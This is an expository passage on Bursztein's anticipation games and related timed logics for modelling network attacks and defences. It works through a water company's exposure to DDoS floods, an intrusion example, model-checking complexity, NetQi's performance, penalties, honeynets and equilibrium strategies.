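Some preconditions concern the target's neighbours in the dependency graph. They use the operator ♦ (diamond), where ♦F is true of a service if at least one service it needs satisfies F. When a flood has exhausted D, ♦Exhausted is true of the portal P and the console K, which both need D, but false of the pumping station W, which needs only K.

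A related operator, ♦≡, refers to services that can replace each other. The modeller marks such services as equivalent, and ♦≡F is true of a service if it or one of its equivalents satisfies F. Bursztein's thesis combines the two operators in a rule for collateral effects:

Avail ∧ ♦¬♦≡Avail —(Δ, attacker, DefunctProp)→ ¬Avail.

In words, an available service can fail if it needs something for which no equivalent is still available. This rule shows that the water company needs only one of the two name servers, which the arrows alone could not show. The thesis gives a real example from 6 February 2007, when an attack hit 6 of the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's naming system and users hardly noticed because the others still answered.

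Bursztein uses one player for both intruders and accidents, so the rule for collateral effects belongs to the attacker. This fits floods badly because the attacker can take only one action at a time. The failure of D would spread to P, K and W in three successive moves, and the attacker could do nothing else meanwhile. A model of DDoS attacks works better if it recalculates which services are available after every change of state, as in the water company's table of losses.

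### A race for the name server

Suppose the attacker needs two hours to build up a flood that exhausts D, and the defender needs three hours to put filtering in place, which also restores the service. Leaving out the costs, the two rules are:

Public ∧ ¬Filtered —(2 hours, attacker, Flood)→ Exhausted

¬Filtered —(3 hours, defender, Filter)→ Filtered ∧ ¬Exhausted

A precondition must hold for the whole duration of the action, and not only when the player launches it. If the opponent makes it false before the action is complete, the action fails. Bursztein describes the player as taken by surprise. The defender's loss therefore depends on when the filtering starts:

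| Filtering starts | Filter ready | Outage of D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours before the flood | hour 1 | none, since the flood fails | 0 |
| at the same time as the flood | hour 3 | from hour 2 to hour 3 | 15 |
| when D fails | hour 5 | from hour 2 to hour 5 | 45 |

If filtering starts r hours after the attacker launches the flood (with r negative if it starts earlier), the loss is 15 × max(0, 1 + r). A defender who only reacts loses 45 units, and one who correctly predicts the attack can avoid the whole loss. At r = −1 both actions finish at the same moment. The model allows either order, but the order does not affect the loss here because the filter would restore D at the instant D failed.

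A small change to a precondition can reverse the result. In this example, the flood doesn't interrupt the filtering because the filtering rule requires only that D has no filter yet. If the engineers had to connect through D to set up the filter, the precondition would also need to include ¬Exhausted. If both actions started at the same time, the flood would then make the filtering fail at hour 2. The outage would continue indefinitely, because an effect in an anticipation game lasts until another action reverses it. Modeling a flood that ends by itself requires a separate rule.

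The outcome also depends on when a player learns that an action has failed. The formal definition in Bursztein's thesis cancels the action immediately, so the player can start another. In the plays that Bursztein's software prints, the player stays busy until the action was due to finish. Suppose the defender starts filtering D two hours before the flood, finishes at hour 1 and immediately begins to filter K, which will take until hour 4. An attacker who switches to K at hour 1 takes it down at hour 3, and the company loses 14 units. An attacker who notices the failure only at hour 2 can't exhaust K before its filter is ready at hour 4, and the company loses nothing.

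### An intrusion, move by move

Bursztein's published example concerns an intrusion rather than a flood, but players interrupt each other in the same way. It uses the network of three client computers, a web server, an email server and a user database. Both servers are vulnerable and open to the internet. A zero-day exploit, which uses an undisclosed vulnerability, takes the attacker 2 units of time and costs 20,000. A public exploit takes 7 units and costs 5,000. Patching takes the defender 3 units and costs 500, so it finishes before the public exploit but after the zero-day. Firewalling, which blocks outside access, takes only 1 unit but costs 10,000 because it also shuts out legitimate users. Bursztein intends these numbers as rough orders of magnitude.

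| Time | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Launches a zero-day exploit against the web server | Starts to firewall the web server |
| 1 | | Completes the firewall and starts to patch the web server |
| 2 | Fails, and launches a zero-day exploit against the email server | |
| 4 | Compromises the email server and starts on the database | Completes the patch and starts to reopen the web server |
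| 5 | | Reopens the web server and starts to patch the email server |
| 8 | Compromises the database | Completes the patch of the email server |

At time 1, the web server stops being public, so the attacker's first exploit can't succeed. The attacker finds this out at time 2, after spending 20,000. The defender has surprised the attacker, but has also left the email server undefended.

The attacker and the defender both finish an action at time 8, and the model permits either order. Bursztein used his software to find the play with the highest reward for the attacker, so the attacker's move comes first. If the defender's patch had come first, the attacker would have lost the email server and, with it, the route to the database.

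The defender could have avoided this by patching the email server at time 4 and reopening the web server afterwards. The patch would have been ready at time 7. Every move open to the attacker at time 4 started from the email server and took 4 units, so all of them would have failed, and no vulnerable service would have remained. However, the web server would have stayed closed to the public until time 8 instead of time 5.

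The patch at time 5 conflicts with the rule as Bursztein prints it, which allows patching only if the attacker has not yet compromised the service. This condition is probably a misprint, because the rule also removes the compromise, which would be pointless if only uncompromised services could be patched. *Using Strategy Objectives for Network Security Analysis* (Bursztein, 2009) gives a version that requires only a vulnerability.

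The attacker reaches the database by following a dependency. Bursztein defines two rules for such moves, each taking 4 time units. The first lets the attacker move from a compromised service to one it depends on, for example by finding the database password in the server's configuration files. The second lets the attacker move to a service that depends on the compromised one, as when a hijacked name server sends its users to fake websites. Attack paths can therefore run both with and against the arrows of the dependency graph. From the database, the attacker moves to the web server and then to the clients, and holds all six nodes by time 32.

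The attacker compromises the web server at time 16 even though the defender patched it at time 4, because moving along a dependency doesn't require a vulnerability. The defender does nothing after time 8 because patching and firewalling apply only to vulnerable services, and none are left, so the defender can't clean the database. The larger set of rules in Bursztein's thesis includes an action that recovers any compromised service. The attacker's complete victory is therefore largely due to a missing rule, and a modeller who omits one of the defender's options when modelling a flood will get equally misleading results.

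A flood gives the attacker no access, so it can't be a step in this kind of path, but it can make another attack possible. Suppose an intruder can tamper with the pumping station unnoticed only while the console is down. The tampering rule would then have ♦¬Avail in its precondition. Flooding D makes K unavailable, which makes ♦¬Avail true of W, so the attack path has two steps, the flood and then the tampering.

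Even this small network allows too many plays for an analyst to check by hand. *A Logical Framework for Evaluating Network Resilience Against Faults and Attacks* (Bursztein, 2007) reports 4,011 different plays, which pass through 40,825 states.

### What trees and attack graphs leave out

Older models of attack paths are simpler and often much faster to analyse. An attack tree, for example, has the attacker's goal at its root and the ways of achieving it as branches. For the goal "cut off the pumping station's instructions", the tree would have two alternative branches, "flood D" and "flood K". If the company had two name servers, the first branch would split into "flood D1" and "flood D2", and the attacker would need to flood both. An analyst can add a cost to each branch and find the cheapest attack, but the tree does not model a defender or time.

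Analysts usually use attack graphs to find every route to a target, and can generate them automatically for very large networks. Bursztein reports that in 2006 the tool NetSPA could analyse simulated networks of up to 50,000 machines in under four minutes. This speed depended partly on the assumption that an attacker never loses a possibility once gained. Under that assumption, a defender cannot restore a service or close a route, so the analysis cannot represent the water company's filter.

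An attack–defence tree adds countermeasures to the attacks they block, and sometimes the attacker's responses to them. The water company's tree would have "filter D" attached to "flood D". The basic form has no durations, so filtering counts as defeating the flood whether the filtering starts two hours before the attack or two hours after. Researchers have since developed versions of both kinds of tree that include time and order.

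| Model | Responses by the defender | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | None | None in the basic form |
| Attack graph | None in the basic form | Order of steps; some versions estimate how long an attack takes |
| Attack–defence tree | Countermeasures attached to attacks | None in the basic form |
| Anticipation game | Actions of a second player | A duration for every action |

A game model that leaves out time allows impossible plays. Bursztein points out in his 2009 slides that a defender could patch a thousand services instantly, or an attacker could compromise a thousand before the defender reacted. Such a model also treats fast and slow threats alike. Infections by the computer worm Code Red peaked after five hours, and infections by Slammer in less than ten minutes, so a defence that takes an hour might be useful against Code Red but not Slammer.

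Attack graphs can also be the starting point for a game. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) generates an attack graph from network scans and system configurations, then adds rules for defences that react to an attack or prevent the next one. A program can use the resulting game to derive a strategy that guarantees a stated property. This saves much of the manual work of building a game, though an expert still has to supply the defences.

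### Guarantees that hold against every attack

An infrastructure operator usually wants a guarantee that holds in every play, that is, every way the game can go, such as "customers can always reach at least one name server". Bursztein and Goubault-Larrecq express such guarantees in a version of timed alternating-time temporal logic (TATL), a formal language for what a player can ensure over time. Model checking is the automatic procedure that determines whether a game satisfies a TATL formula.

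In this language, the survivability of a service is

⟨⟨defender⟩⟩ □ ♦≡Avail.

⟨⟨defender⟩⟩ means that the defender has a strategy that works whatever the attacker does, □ means "at every future moment", and ♦≡Avail means that the service or one of its equivalents is available. The whole formula means that the defender can always keep at least one of these services available. Time must also keep moving, so neither player can win by taking an endless series of instantaneous actions.

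With a single name server and a simultaneous start, the property is false, because D is down from hour 2 to hour 3. With two equivalent name servers and the same rules, it is true. The defender starts by filtering D2. If the attacker floods D1 first, D2 is safe from hour 3, before a second flood could exhaust it at hour 4. If the attacker floods D2 first, the filter restores it at hour 3, and D1 stays up until at least hour 4. So one server is always available, provided it can carry the full load. But if another rule let the attacker flood both servers at once in two hours, the property would be false again.

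The French mobile operator Bouygues Telecom lacked this kind of survivability in 2004, when both of its authentication servers failed and its customers couldn't make or receive calls for several hours. The number of customers affected is uncertain, since Bursztein's thesis gives 6 million and his 2009 slides give 3.2 million phones.

Many operators would accept a short outage. The thesis therefore includes a weaker property, which requires that whenever no equivalent service is available, the defender can restore one within d hours and then keep it available for at least d′ hours. The water company satisfies the first part with d = 1 if it starts filtering when the flood starts, but needs d = 3 if it waits until D fails. The second part excludes a service that comes back for five minutes and fails again, which matters when an attack comes in waves.

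### Why checking every play is hard

Checking such a formula on an anticipation game is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems an algorithm can solve in at most exponential time relative to the size of the input. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so better software can speed up the check for many games but can't make it fast for every large one.

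The upper layer has at most about 2^(s × n) × (r × s)² positions, where s is the number of services, n the number of properties and r the number of rules. For the water company's four services, three properties and two rules, the bound is about 262,000 positions. A fifth service would raise it to nearly 3.3 million. A play can't reach all of these positions, so the bound usually overestimates the work.

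The proof suggests that simplifying the dependency graph won't remove the difficulty. Bursztein encodes a general computation as a game whose dependency graph has one node and no arrows, so the complexity comes from the properties and rules. The players' actions carry out the computation by changing the node's properties. The defender can't simply refuse to move, because the attacker can launch an action that wins the game after 2 units of time unless the defender takes its next step, which needs only 1.

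Sources disagree about whether model checking for TATL, the underlying logic, is decidable. *Timed Obstruction Logic* (Leneutre, Malvone and Ortiz, 2025) cites earlier work for the claim that it is undecidable when time is continuous, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. Bursztein's result relies on a different earlier paper, which proved that the problem is decidable. Both claims can be correct only if they use different definitions, for example of what a strategy may depend on. Bursztein's software avoids most of the difficulty by completing every action as soon as its duration has passed, so it doesn't have to consider all possible delays.

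### Blocking moves on a budget

In Leneutre and colleagues' timed obstruction logic, by contrast, the attacker moves through a graph of possible situations, and the defender blocks some of the attacker's next moves. Each move has a weight, and the moves blocked in a round can have a total weight of at most n. Blocked moves become available again in the next round, so blocking resembles temporary filtering more than patching, which removes a vulnerability permanently.

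The formulas can include deadlines. One of their examples is

j.⟨n⟩((φ₁ ∧ j ≤ 7) U φ₂),

where ⟨n⟩ means that the defender has a strategy within the budget n, j is a clock that starts at zero, and U means "until". If φ₁ means "the console is available" and φ₂ means "the backup link is ready", the water company can keep its console available until the backup link is ready, which happens within seven hours. The guarantee covers every route that the defender leaves open to the attacker.

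Model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the input. Every PSPACE problem is also in EXPTIME, and most computer scientists believe that EXPTIME-complete problems are harder. But the two logics address different problems, because a timed rule gives the defender's action a duration, whereas in obstruction logic the defender blocks a move instantly. To represent a filter that takes three hours to set up, the modeller would have to build the delay into the graph.

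*A Verification Framework for Obstruction, Probability, and Time* (Dahani, Leneutre and colleagues, 2026) adds probabilities. Its logic can express that an attacker's chance of reaching a critical system within a given time stays below a chosen limit, if the defender can block moves up to a fixed cost at each step. The paper applies this logic to moving-target defence in cars. The defender keeps changing the system, for example by relocating services or randomising routes, so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Checking the formulas remains PSPACE-complete when the model has one clock. In the model, the defender always knows the current state.

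Dahani and colleagues' treatment of blocked moves could make an attack look less dangerous than it is. If an attack step leads to the console with probability 0.6 and to the portal with probability 0.4, and the defender blocks the way to the console, the model leaves the portal at 0.4 and discards the remaining 0.6. The calculation therefore omits an attacker who would have switched to the portal. Dahani and colleagues choose this treatment because it matches how attack graphs represent a removed step, but the water company's attacker switches targets whenever a filter blocks a flood. The budget also favors the defender because it resets at every step, so a company that can afford 3 units of filtering per step never runs out of money, however long the attack lasts.

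## Choosing a plan against the opponent's strongest play

When a guarantee fails, a model checker can return a counterexample, a play in which the attacker gets through. A large network usually has many counterexamples, and in his 2009 slides Bursztein asks which one the defender should deal with first. To choose, he attaches costs and rewards to the players' actions and has a program search for the play that best meets a stated objective.

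### How the search ranks plays

The program generates the plays that the rules allow, discards those that break a constraint, and ranks the rest. It can rank them by the player's own reward and cost, the opponent's reward and cost, and the duration of the play.

A player's cost is the sum of the costs of all the rules the player has used. Failed actions count in full, because an exploit costs the same whether or not it works. A player earns a reward only when an action succeeds and the modeller has marked its rule as granting one. The reward equals the target's value in the dependency graph. In Bursztein's example, patching a service earns the defender a reward because it removes the vulnerability permanently, while firewalling earns none because it only blocks access temporarily.

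An analyst describes the play to look for with a tuple:

S = (name, P, O, R, C)

- **P** is the player for whom the program searches.
- **O** is the set of numerical objectives, such as MIN(cost) or time < 10.
- **R** is the order of priority among the objectives.
- **C** is the set of constraints that the play must satisfy.

For example, a defender who wants to patch a network cheaply could use

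S = (patch, defender, MIN(cost), cost, □¬Compr ∧ († ∧ ¬Vuln)).

Here † is true only in the last state of the play. The program should find the defender's lowest-cost play in which the attacker never compromises a service and no service is vulnerable at the end. If the objectives were MIN(cost) ∧ MIN(time), the analyst would also have to rank them, as either cost > time or time > cost.

Bursztein uses "strategy" for the play that the program returns, which is a single course of events with both players' moves already fixed. In game theory, a strategy is a plan that covers every situation.

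### Never compromised, or clean at the end

The constraint "not compromised" can apply to the whole play or only to its last state. Bursztein's example network has three clients, a web server, an email server and a database. When he requires only that the network be uncompromised at the end, the program returns a play that costs the defender 1,000. In this play, the attacker uses zero-day exploits to take the web server at time 2 and the email server at time 4. The defender's patches remove the attacker from the web server at time 3 and from the email server at time 6, so the attacker's move to the database fails at time 8.

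The input file in Bursztein's thesis allows patches to compromised services, which confirms the misprint in the patching rule.

An attacker who holds a server for even one unit of time may copy its passwords. A defender who wants to prevent this needs the stricter constraint □¬Compr, and the play Bursztein recommends under that constraint costs 21,000.

Neither kind of constraint suits a DDoS flood very well. "Available at the end" allows a week-long outage if the service recovers, while "always available" rules out even a one-minute outage. A model of these attacks needs to penalize outages according to how long they last.

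### Why the cheapest play is misleading

With the stricter constraint and MIN(cost) as the only objective, the program again finds a play that costs the defender just 1,000. In this play, the attacker's public exploit against the web server takes 7 units of time. The defender patches the email server by time 3 and the web server by time 6, so the attack fails. A zero-day exploit takes only 2 units, so it would have finished before the defender patched either server.

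The search returns this play because it minimises cost(d, a) over both the defender's moves, d, and the attacker's moves, a. This amounts to letting the defender choose the attacker's moves too, and the cost is lowest when the attacker blunders.

Bursztein's repair is to add the opponent's cost as an objective and give it priority:

S = (patch, defender, MIN(cost) ∧ MAX(ocost), ocost > cost, □¬Compr ∧ († ∧ ¬Vuln)).

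The program now looks for the plays in which the attacker spends the most, and picks the one among them that costs the defender least:

| Time | Defender | Attacker | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts to firewall the web server | Launches a zero-day exploit against the web server | 0 |
| 1 | Completes the firewall and starts on the email server | | 10,000 |
| 2 | Completes the second firewall and starts to patch the web server | Fails, and launches a zero-day exploit against the email server | 20,000 |
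| 4 | | Fails again, having spent 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | Completes the patch and starts to reopen the web server | | 20,500 |
| 6 | Reopens the web server and starts to patch the email server | | 20,500 |
| 9 | Completes the patch and starts to reopen the email server | | 21,000 |
| 10 | Reopens the email server | | 21,000 |

Nearly all of the 21,000 is the price of shutting out legitimate users while the servers are vulnerable.

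An attacker's spending can be used to measure its strength only if better attacks cost more. In his slides, Bursztein assumes that faster actions are more expensive. This is plausible for exploits but less so for floods, because saturating a well-connected website may take far more traffic than filling a small gateway's connection table.

Suppose the water company's internet provider already protects the name server, and the company has one filter that can protect either the portal P or the console K. The attacker needs 5 units of resources to flood P and 2 to flood K. The company requires that K never fail.

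| Play | Does K stay up? | Attacker's cost | Company's loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter P, flood P | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Filter P, flood K | No | 2 | 14 |
| Filter K, flood P | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| Filter K, flood K | Yes | 2 | 0 |

The search discards the second play because K fails. Of the other three, the attacker spends most in the two plays that flood P, and the company loses less if the filter is on P. The program therefore returns "filter P, flood P". A company that followed this advice would leave its console open to a cheaper attack that costs it 14 units an hour. The program's advice doesn't account for this attack because the constraint removed the play that contains it.

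Maximising the attacker's reward instead, without the constraint, wouldn't solve the problem, because any method that ranks complete plays chooses moves for both sides at once. If the reward equals the company's loss, the program would return "filter P, flood K", in which the defender is the one who blunders.

### Dominance, worst cases and full plans

Bursztein calls the firewall-first play a strictly dominant strategy, but it doesn't meet the usual definition. Let u(s, t) be a player's payoff from strategy s when the opponent uses strategy t. The lecture notes *Science of Security and Game Theory* call s* dominant (in the weak sense) if u(s*, t) ≥ u(s, t) for every s and t, so s* is always optimal. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* illustrates this with two arrested accomplices, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

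If the attacker has only the public exploit, patching immediately is as safe as firewalling first and costs 20,000 less.

Bursztein also describes his aim as finding the best option against the worst case. Game theorists call this a maximin choice: for each strategy, find the lowest payoff that an opponent could inflict, then choose the strategy for which this payoff is highest. With costs instead of payoffs, the defender chooses d to minimise the maximum of cost(d, a) over all a. In the patching example, let L be the damage from a successful intrusion:

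| | Attacker uses a public exploit | Attacker uses a zero-day exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at once | 1,000 | 1,000 + L |
| Firewall first | 21,000 | 21,000 |

Firewalling has the lower worst-case cost if L is more than 20,000. But if the defender thinks a zero-day attack has probability q, patching at once costs less on average when q × L is below 20,000. If L is 100,000, patching costs less for any q below 20%. The constraint □¬Compr in effect makes L infinite, so the program never compares the two plans this way.

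Firewalling first always works only if the defender wins ties, but the table assumes it works regardless, as Bursztein's thesis claims. Suppose the attacker starts with the email server instead of the web server. The exploit then succeeds at time 2, just as the defender completes the second firewall. The model allows either event to happen first, so the attacker may get in. Firewalling the email server first only leaves the web server exposed in the same way. The search can't reveal this weakness because it discards every play in which the attacker compromises a service.

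The attacker's plans can fail in the same way. For a game without firewalls, the thesis gives a "strictly dominant" play in which the defender patches the email server first. The attacker takes the web server at time 2, reaches the database at time 6 and has taken every node at least once by time 30. If the defender starts with the web server instead, the attacker loses it at time 3. At time 6, the move to the database fails and the defender finishes patching the email server, which leaves the attacker with nothing.

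The slides define a dominant strategy differently again, as one that beats the greatest number of opposing strategies, and a strictly dominant strategy as one that beats them all. A strictly dominant defence would guarantee success, but a dominant one is less reliable because an attacker will choose from the strategies that still work against it. For example, a defence that stops nine slow floods but not a tenth, fast one beats 90% of the attacks and may still fail every time.

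Bursztein also writes in the slides that Nash equilibrium is "not applicable" here, right after warning that players do best when their opponents make mistakes. But an equilibrium rules out such mistakes, because each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. An equilibrium may also require a mixed strategy, which a single play can't express.

A modeller can test a selected play by fixing the defender's moves, dropping the constraint and searching for the attacker's most rewarding reply. Repeating this for every fixed sequence of defensive moves and choosing the one with the smallest worst-case loss gives a true maximin choice among those sequences. A defender who can react to the attacker may do better than any fixed sequence. The modeller can check the formula ⟨⟨defender⟩⟩□¬Compr to find out whether some reactive plan keeps Compr false whatever the attacker does, but this check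 doesn't calculate the defender's loss.

### Acting at once, with no memory

In the search, both players act as fast as possible and have no memory of earlier encounters. Bursztein argues in the thesis that this fits a new attack, where both sides want to be quick and neither knows how the other will react, and adds that defenders very rarely know or recognise their attackers.

The assumption that a player must always act at once is less suitable for a DDoS campaign that comes in waves, like the one against Deutsche Bahn. An attacker may stop the flood, wait until the company switches off its expensive filter, and then start again. The modeller could add a "wait" rule with a fixed duration, but every extra rule increases the number of plays.

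Bursztein suggests treating a repeated contest as a series of memoryless games, removing some plays after each round because a player has learned from them. He argues that a program can then still solve the problem in finite time. But the modeller has to decide what each player learns. After one failed flood, for example, an attacker might conclude that the target has a permanent filter, or only that its staff responded quickly that day.

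### A price for every hour of outage

In the basic game, a player pays only when using a rule, so an outage of ten hours costs no more than an outage of one. Bursztein, in *Multiple-Sites Defense Strategy*, adds penalties, which are costs that grow for as long as a condition holds. A penalty has four parts:

(player, node, condition, F)

F(x) is the amount that the player pays for the x-th unit of time since the condition became true. Bursztein's example is a denial-of-service attack on a web server that earns a company $1,000 an hour in sales:

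(defender, web server, ¬Avail, F(x) = 1,000).

A three-hour outage therefore adds $3,000 to the defender's cost. The attacker's choice of target and the defender's speed now both affect the ranking of plays.

The water company needs three such penalties, with F(x) = 1 for the portal, 4 for the console and 10 for the pumping station. When a flood exhausts the name server, all three penalties apply and total 15 an hour. F can also change over time. If the pumping station can run for two hours on its last instructions, its penalty is 0 for those two hours and 10 for each hour after that.

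Penalties can also represent the cost of a defence. Suppose filtering the name server costs 3 units an hour, and add this to the race in which the flood takes two hours to build up and the filter three hours to install. Over the ten hours after the attacker launches the flood, the company pays:

| Filtering starts | Outage | Filtering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours before the flood | 0 | 9 × 3 = 27 | 27 |
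| At the same time as the flood | 15 | 7 × 3 = 21 | 36 |
| When the name server fails | 45 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 60 |

If no attack comes, the defender still loses 27 by filtering early but nothing by waiting. Early filtering therefore gives a lower average loss only if the chance of an attack in this period is above 27/60, or 45%, and the attacker doesn't switch to the console.

Some costs fall over time. For a monitoring system that needs a lot of attention at first, Bursztein suggests F(x) = int(1000/x) + y, where x is the hour, int rounds to a whole number, and y is the lowest hourly cost. If y is 10, monitoring costs 1,010 in the first hour and 110 in the tenth.

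Permanent outages are harder to rank. In an infinite play, their penalties recur in every cycle, so the total is infinite whether the outage affects the portal or the pumping station. The modeller can avoid this by comparing plays over a fixed period, such as the ten hours above.

### Locations and timelines

By default, a rule applies to every service that meets its precondition, but some rules don't make sense everywhere. Bursztein therefore gives each service a location, usually the site it belongs to. A global rule applies anywhere. A local rule requires the target and the service it depends on to be at the same location, and a transitive rule requires them to be at different locations. Modeling an internet provider that detects a flood and triggers filtering at the water company would require a transitive rule. The analyst can also limit the constraints to certain locations, for example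 to require the company's services, but not the provider's, to stay up.

A timeline represents events that happen in a fixed order, such as the stages in a vulnerability's life. Bursztein models it by adding a virtual node to the dependency graph, with one true-or-false property for each event. In his example, a zero-day exploit exists 48 hours after someone discovers the vulnerability. A custom exploit, which an attacker writes once the flaw is known, becomes possible 288 hours later, and a public exploit and a patch follow after another 48 hours. Each event is a timed rule whose precondition is the event before it.

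Each of these events is an action by one of the players, who can do only one thing at a time, so an event can be delayed until that player is free. In one of the printed plays, the attacker is busy with other attacks until hour 54, so the custom exploit becomes available at hour 342 instead of hour 336. A model of DDoS attacks could have the same problem with outside events such as an election or the arrival of the day shift, which in reality would happen on schedule even if the attacker were busy.

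A related technique allows simultaneous actions. One rule takes up all the preparation time and sets a property to true, and the actions that depend on that property then take no time. The defender can use this to protect any number of sites at once after an alert. An attacker could spend two hours assembling a botnet and then flood several services at once, and the modeller would not need a separate rule for every combination of targets. The modeller would still have to limit how many services the botnet can flood, or the attacker could hit every target at full strength.

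### Decoys that give a warning

Bursztein demonstrates these extensions with a honey-net, a network of decoy services. Legitimate users have no reason to connect to a decoy, so a connection to one is a sign of an attack. The company in the example has a web server, an email server and a database, each with a decoy twin. The real database and its decoy share an unknown vulnerability. The attacker can exploit it in 3 hours for $20,000 with a zero-day exploit, in 4 hours for $2,000 with a custom exploit, or in 7 hours for $200 with a public exploit.

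Without the decoys, patching alone stops only the public exploit. The patch becomes available at hour 385 and takes 6 hours to apply, so it is in place one hour before the exploit would succeed. If the defender also firewalls the vulnerable service as soon as the flaw is known, the custom exploit fails too, but Bursztein considers the firewall unsuitable in most cases because it shuts out legitimate users. The zero-day exploit still succeeds, since nobody else knows about the flaw when the attacker uses it.

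With the decoys, the defender can stop the zero-day exploit if the attacker tries a decoy first. In the printed play, the attacker compromises the decoy database at hour 51 and moves on to the real one. The decoy raises the alarm by hour 52, and the defender immediately firewalls the real database. The second attack fails at hour 54, by which time the attacker has spent $40,000.

An attacker who starts with the real network still wins. The attacker uses a custom exploit to take the real database at hour 389, two hours before the patch is ready, and then uses the database to take the email and web servers by hour 393, for a total of $2,400. The alarm comes only at hour 401, after the attacker has also moved on to a decoy.

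To estimate how much the decoys help, Bursztein assumes that the attacker can't tell real services from decoys and picks one at random. With one real service and n decoys, the attacker hits the real one first with probability 1/(n + 1), so one decoy stops half of the attacks and two stop two-thirds. If two companies each have one real service and one decoy, and any attacked service alerts the others, each real service has a 25% chance of being attacked first. These figures come from counting targets, not from the game, and they hold only if the attacker can't recognise a decoy.

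Decoys are probably less useful against floods, because a DDoS attacker usually aims at a public service whose address is well known. Sharing alerts could still help. The DDoS attacks on Västtrafik came a day after the one on Trafikverket, and a day would have been enough time to install a filter that takes three hours.

It is unclear from the printed costs whether the honey-net is worth its price. In the paper's text, Bursztein sets the loss from closing a real service at $1,000 an hour, but the formulas use 100. Bursztein's thesis uses 1,000 in both the formulas and the input file, so 100 is probably a misprint. In the play where the decoys succeed, the real database stays behind the firewall from hour 52 to hour 398. This should cost $346,000, or $34,600 at the lower rate, but the defender's listed final total is $4,803. The listed total also falls from $4,800 to $4,000 partway through,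 which is impossible for a sum of costs. The order of events may still be right, but a defender who would lose $346,000 might prefer to risk the intrusion.

### What the program can compute

*NetQi* (Bursztein, 2008) describes the program of the same name that carries out these searches. The program is freely available, and Bursztein reports using it to analyse hardware failures, intrusions, worms and multi-site defences. According to his slides, it is about 6,500 lines of C.

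In his 2008 report, Bursztein added three more clients to the small example with 4,011 plays and measured 6.8 seconds for an analysis without strategy objectives. The thesis gives the same time for a version with ten clients and all optimisations switched off, so it isn't clear how large the network was. Adding objectives took little extra time or memory. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of objectives, up to 100, and so did memory use, up to 30.

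Memory stays low because the program doesn't need to store all the plays. It keeps the current play and the best one found so far for each objective. Bursztein's upper limit for memory is

(size of the stored properties) × (services) × (rules) × (objectives + 1).

The proof assumes that a play uses each rule on each service at most twice, once successfully and once unsuccessfully. This is reasonable for patches, which are permanent, but not for floods, which can start and stop repeatedly. With ten services and two rules, one for flooding and one for restoring, the assumption allows at most 40 moves. Ten services that can each be up or down have 1,024 combinations, so a play could last far more than 40 moves before it repeats a state. The result may therefore not hold for a model of DDoS attacks.

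Time is the greater obstacle, because the number of plays grows much faster than the network. Bursztein measured this by adding companies that share one honey-net, with ten services at each site:

| Sites, including the honey-net | Time with one type of exploit | Time with three types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 0.08 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 8.24 seconds | 17 minutes |
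| 5 | 4.6 hours | not reported |

Adding a fifth site multiplied the analysis time by about 2,000. If a sixth did the same, the analysis would take more than a year. Adding vulnerabilities had a similar effect. With two sites, the time rose from 0.03 seconds for one vulnerability to 2 seconds for two, 55 minutes for three, and more than a week for four.

Even these times depend on a shortcut that Bursztein calls early cuts. If a constraint has to hold throughout a play, the program can abandon the play as soon as the constraint fails. In a test with three sites, this reduced the number of plays from 6.1 million to 124,000 and the time from 515 seconds to 9. The table above gives 0.08 seconds for what appears to be the same case, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

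The thesis also reports results for much larger networks. NetQi found an exact defence for 5,200 services with 27,000 random dependencies in 2.4 seconds. But these networks had only three vulnerabilities, so attacks could begin in few places, and early cuts removed most of the plays in which an attack succeeded. Early cuts don't help with the search for the best attack, so Bursztein used a faster method for it, which took 55 seconds. This method may miss the best play, although it always found it on small examples.

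A model of DDoS attacks is likely to be among the slow cases. Attackers can target any internet-facing service, even one without a software flaw, so a network of 5,200 services could have hundreds of starting points instead of three. If the defender accepts short outages and their penalties, the model also has no "always available" constraint, which the program needs to prune the search early. An exact search is therefore realistic for a few critical services and a handful of rules. For a larger network, the modeller has to merge similar services, shorten the game, or accept a plan that may not be the best.

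## How each side predicts the other: equilibrium, commitment, beliefs and limited foresight

A search over complete plays picks the attacker's moves as well as the defender's, so it can recommend a defence that works only if the attacker blunders. To avoid this, the defender needs a separate prediction of what the attacker will do. Researchers make such predictions in several ways, and each way requires the defender to know something different:

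| Approach | What the defender predicts | What the defender has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | The attacker responds as well as possible to the defender's probabilities | Both sides' payoffs |
| Level-k reasoning | The attacker thinks a limited number of steps ahead | How many steps |
| Commitment | The attacker observes the defence and then responds | The attacker's payoffs, and what the attacker can observe |
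| Adversarial risk analysis | Each attack has some probability | A plausible range for the attacker's aims and beliefs |
| Training | The attacker does what a program learned to do in simulated games | A realistic simulator |

The water company's four services are enough to compare most of these. Suppose the company can place one filter in front of the name server D, the console K or the portal P before an attack. The attacker then floods one service for an hour. The filter completely stops any flood of the service behind it. Games that model traffic rates drop this simplification.

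### The equilibrium of the water company's game

The company's losses follow from the dependency graph:

| | Filter at D | Filter at K | Filter at P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood D | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Flood K | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Flood P | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An attacker who expects the filter at D will flood K, and vice versa, so the company has to randomise. If it guards D with probability x and K otherwise, its average loss is 15(1 − x) from a flood of D and 14x from a flood of K. These are equal at x = 15/29, or about 52%, where the average loss is 210/29, or about 7.2.

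The attacker's probabilities are found the same way. If the attacker floods D with probability y and K otherwise, the company loses 14(1 − y) by guarding D and 15y by guarding K. Setting these equal gives y = 14/29. The attacker would do worse by flooding the portal, which causes a loss of at most 1. The company would also do worse by guarding the portal, because it would lose 420/29, or about 14.5.

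To use its half of this solution, the company needs to know only its own losses, not anything about the attacker, and to keep the filter's current position secret. Its average loss is then at most 7.2 whichever service the attacker floods, even if the attacker is irrational or has a different goal. However, this strategy doesn't exploit a predictable opponent. If an attacker floods D every time, the company still loses 7.2 on average, although a defender who knew this habit would lose nothing.

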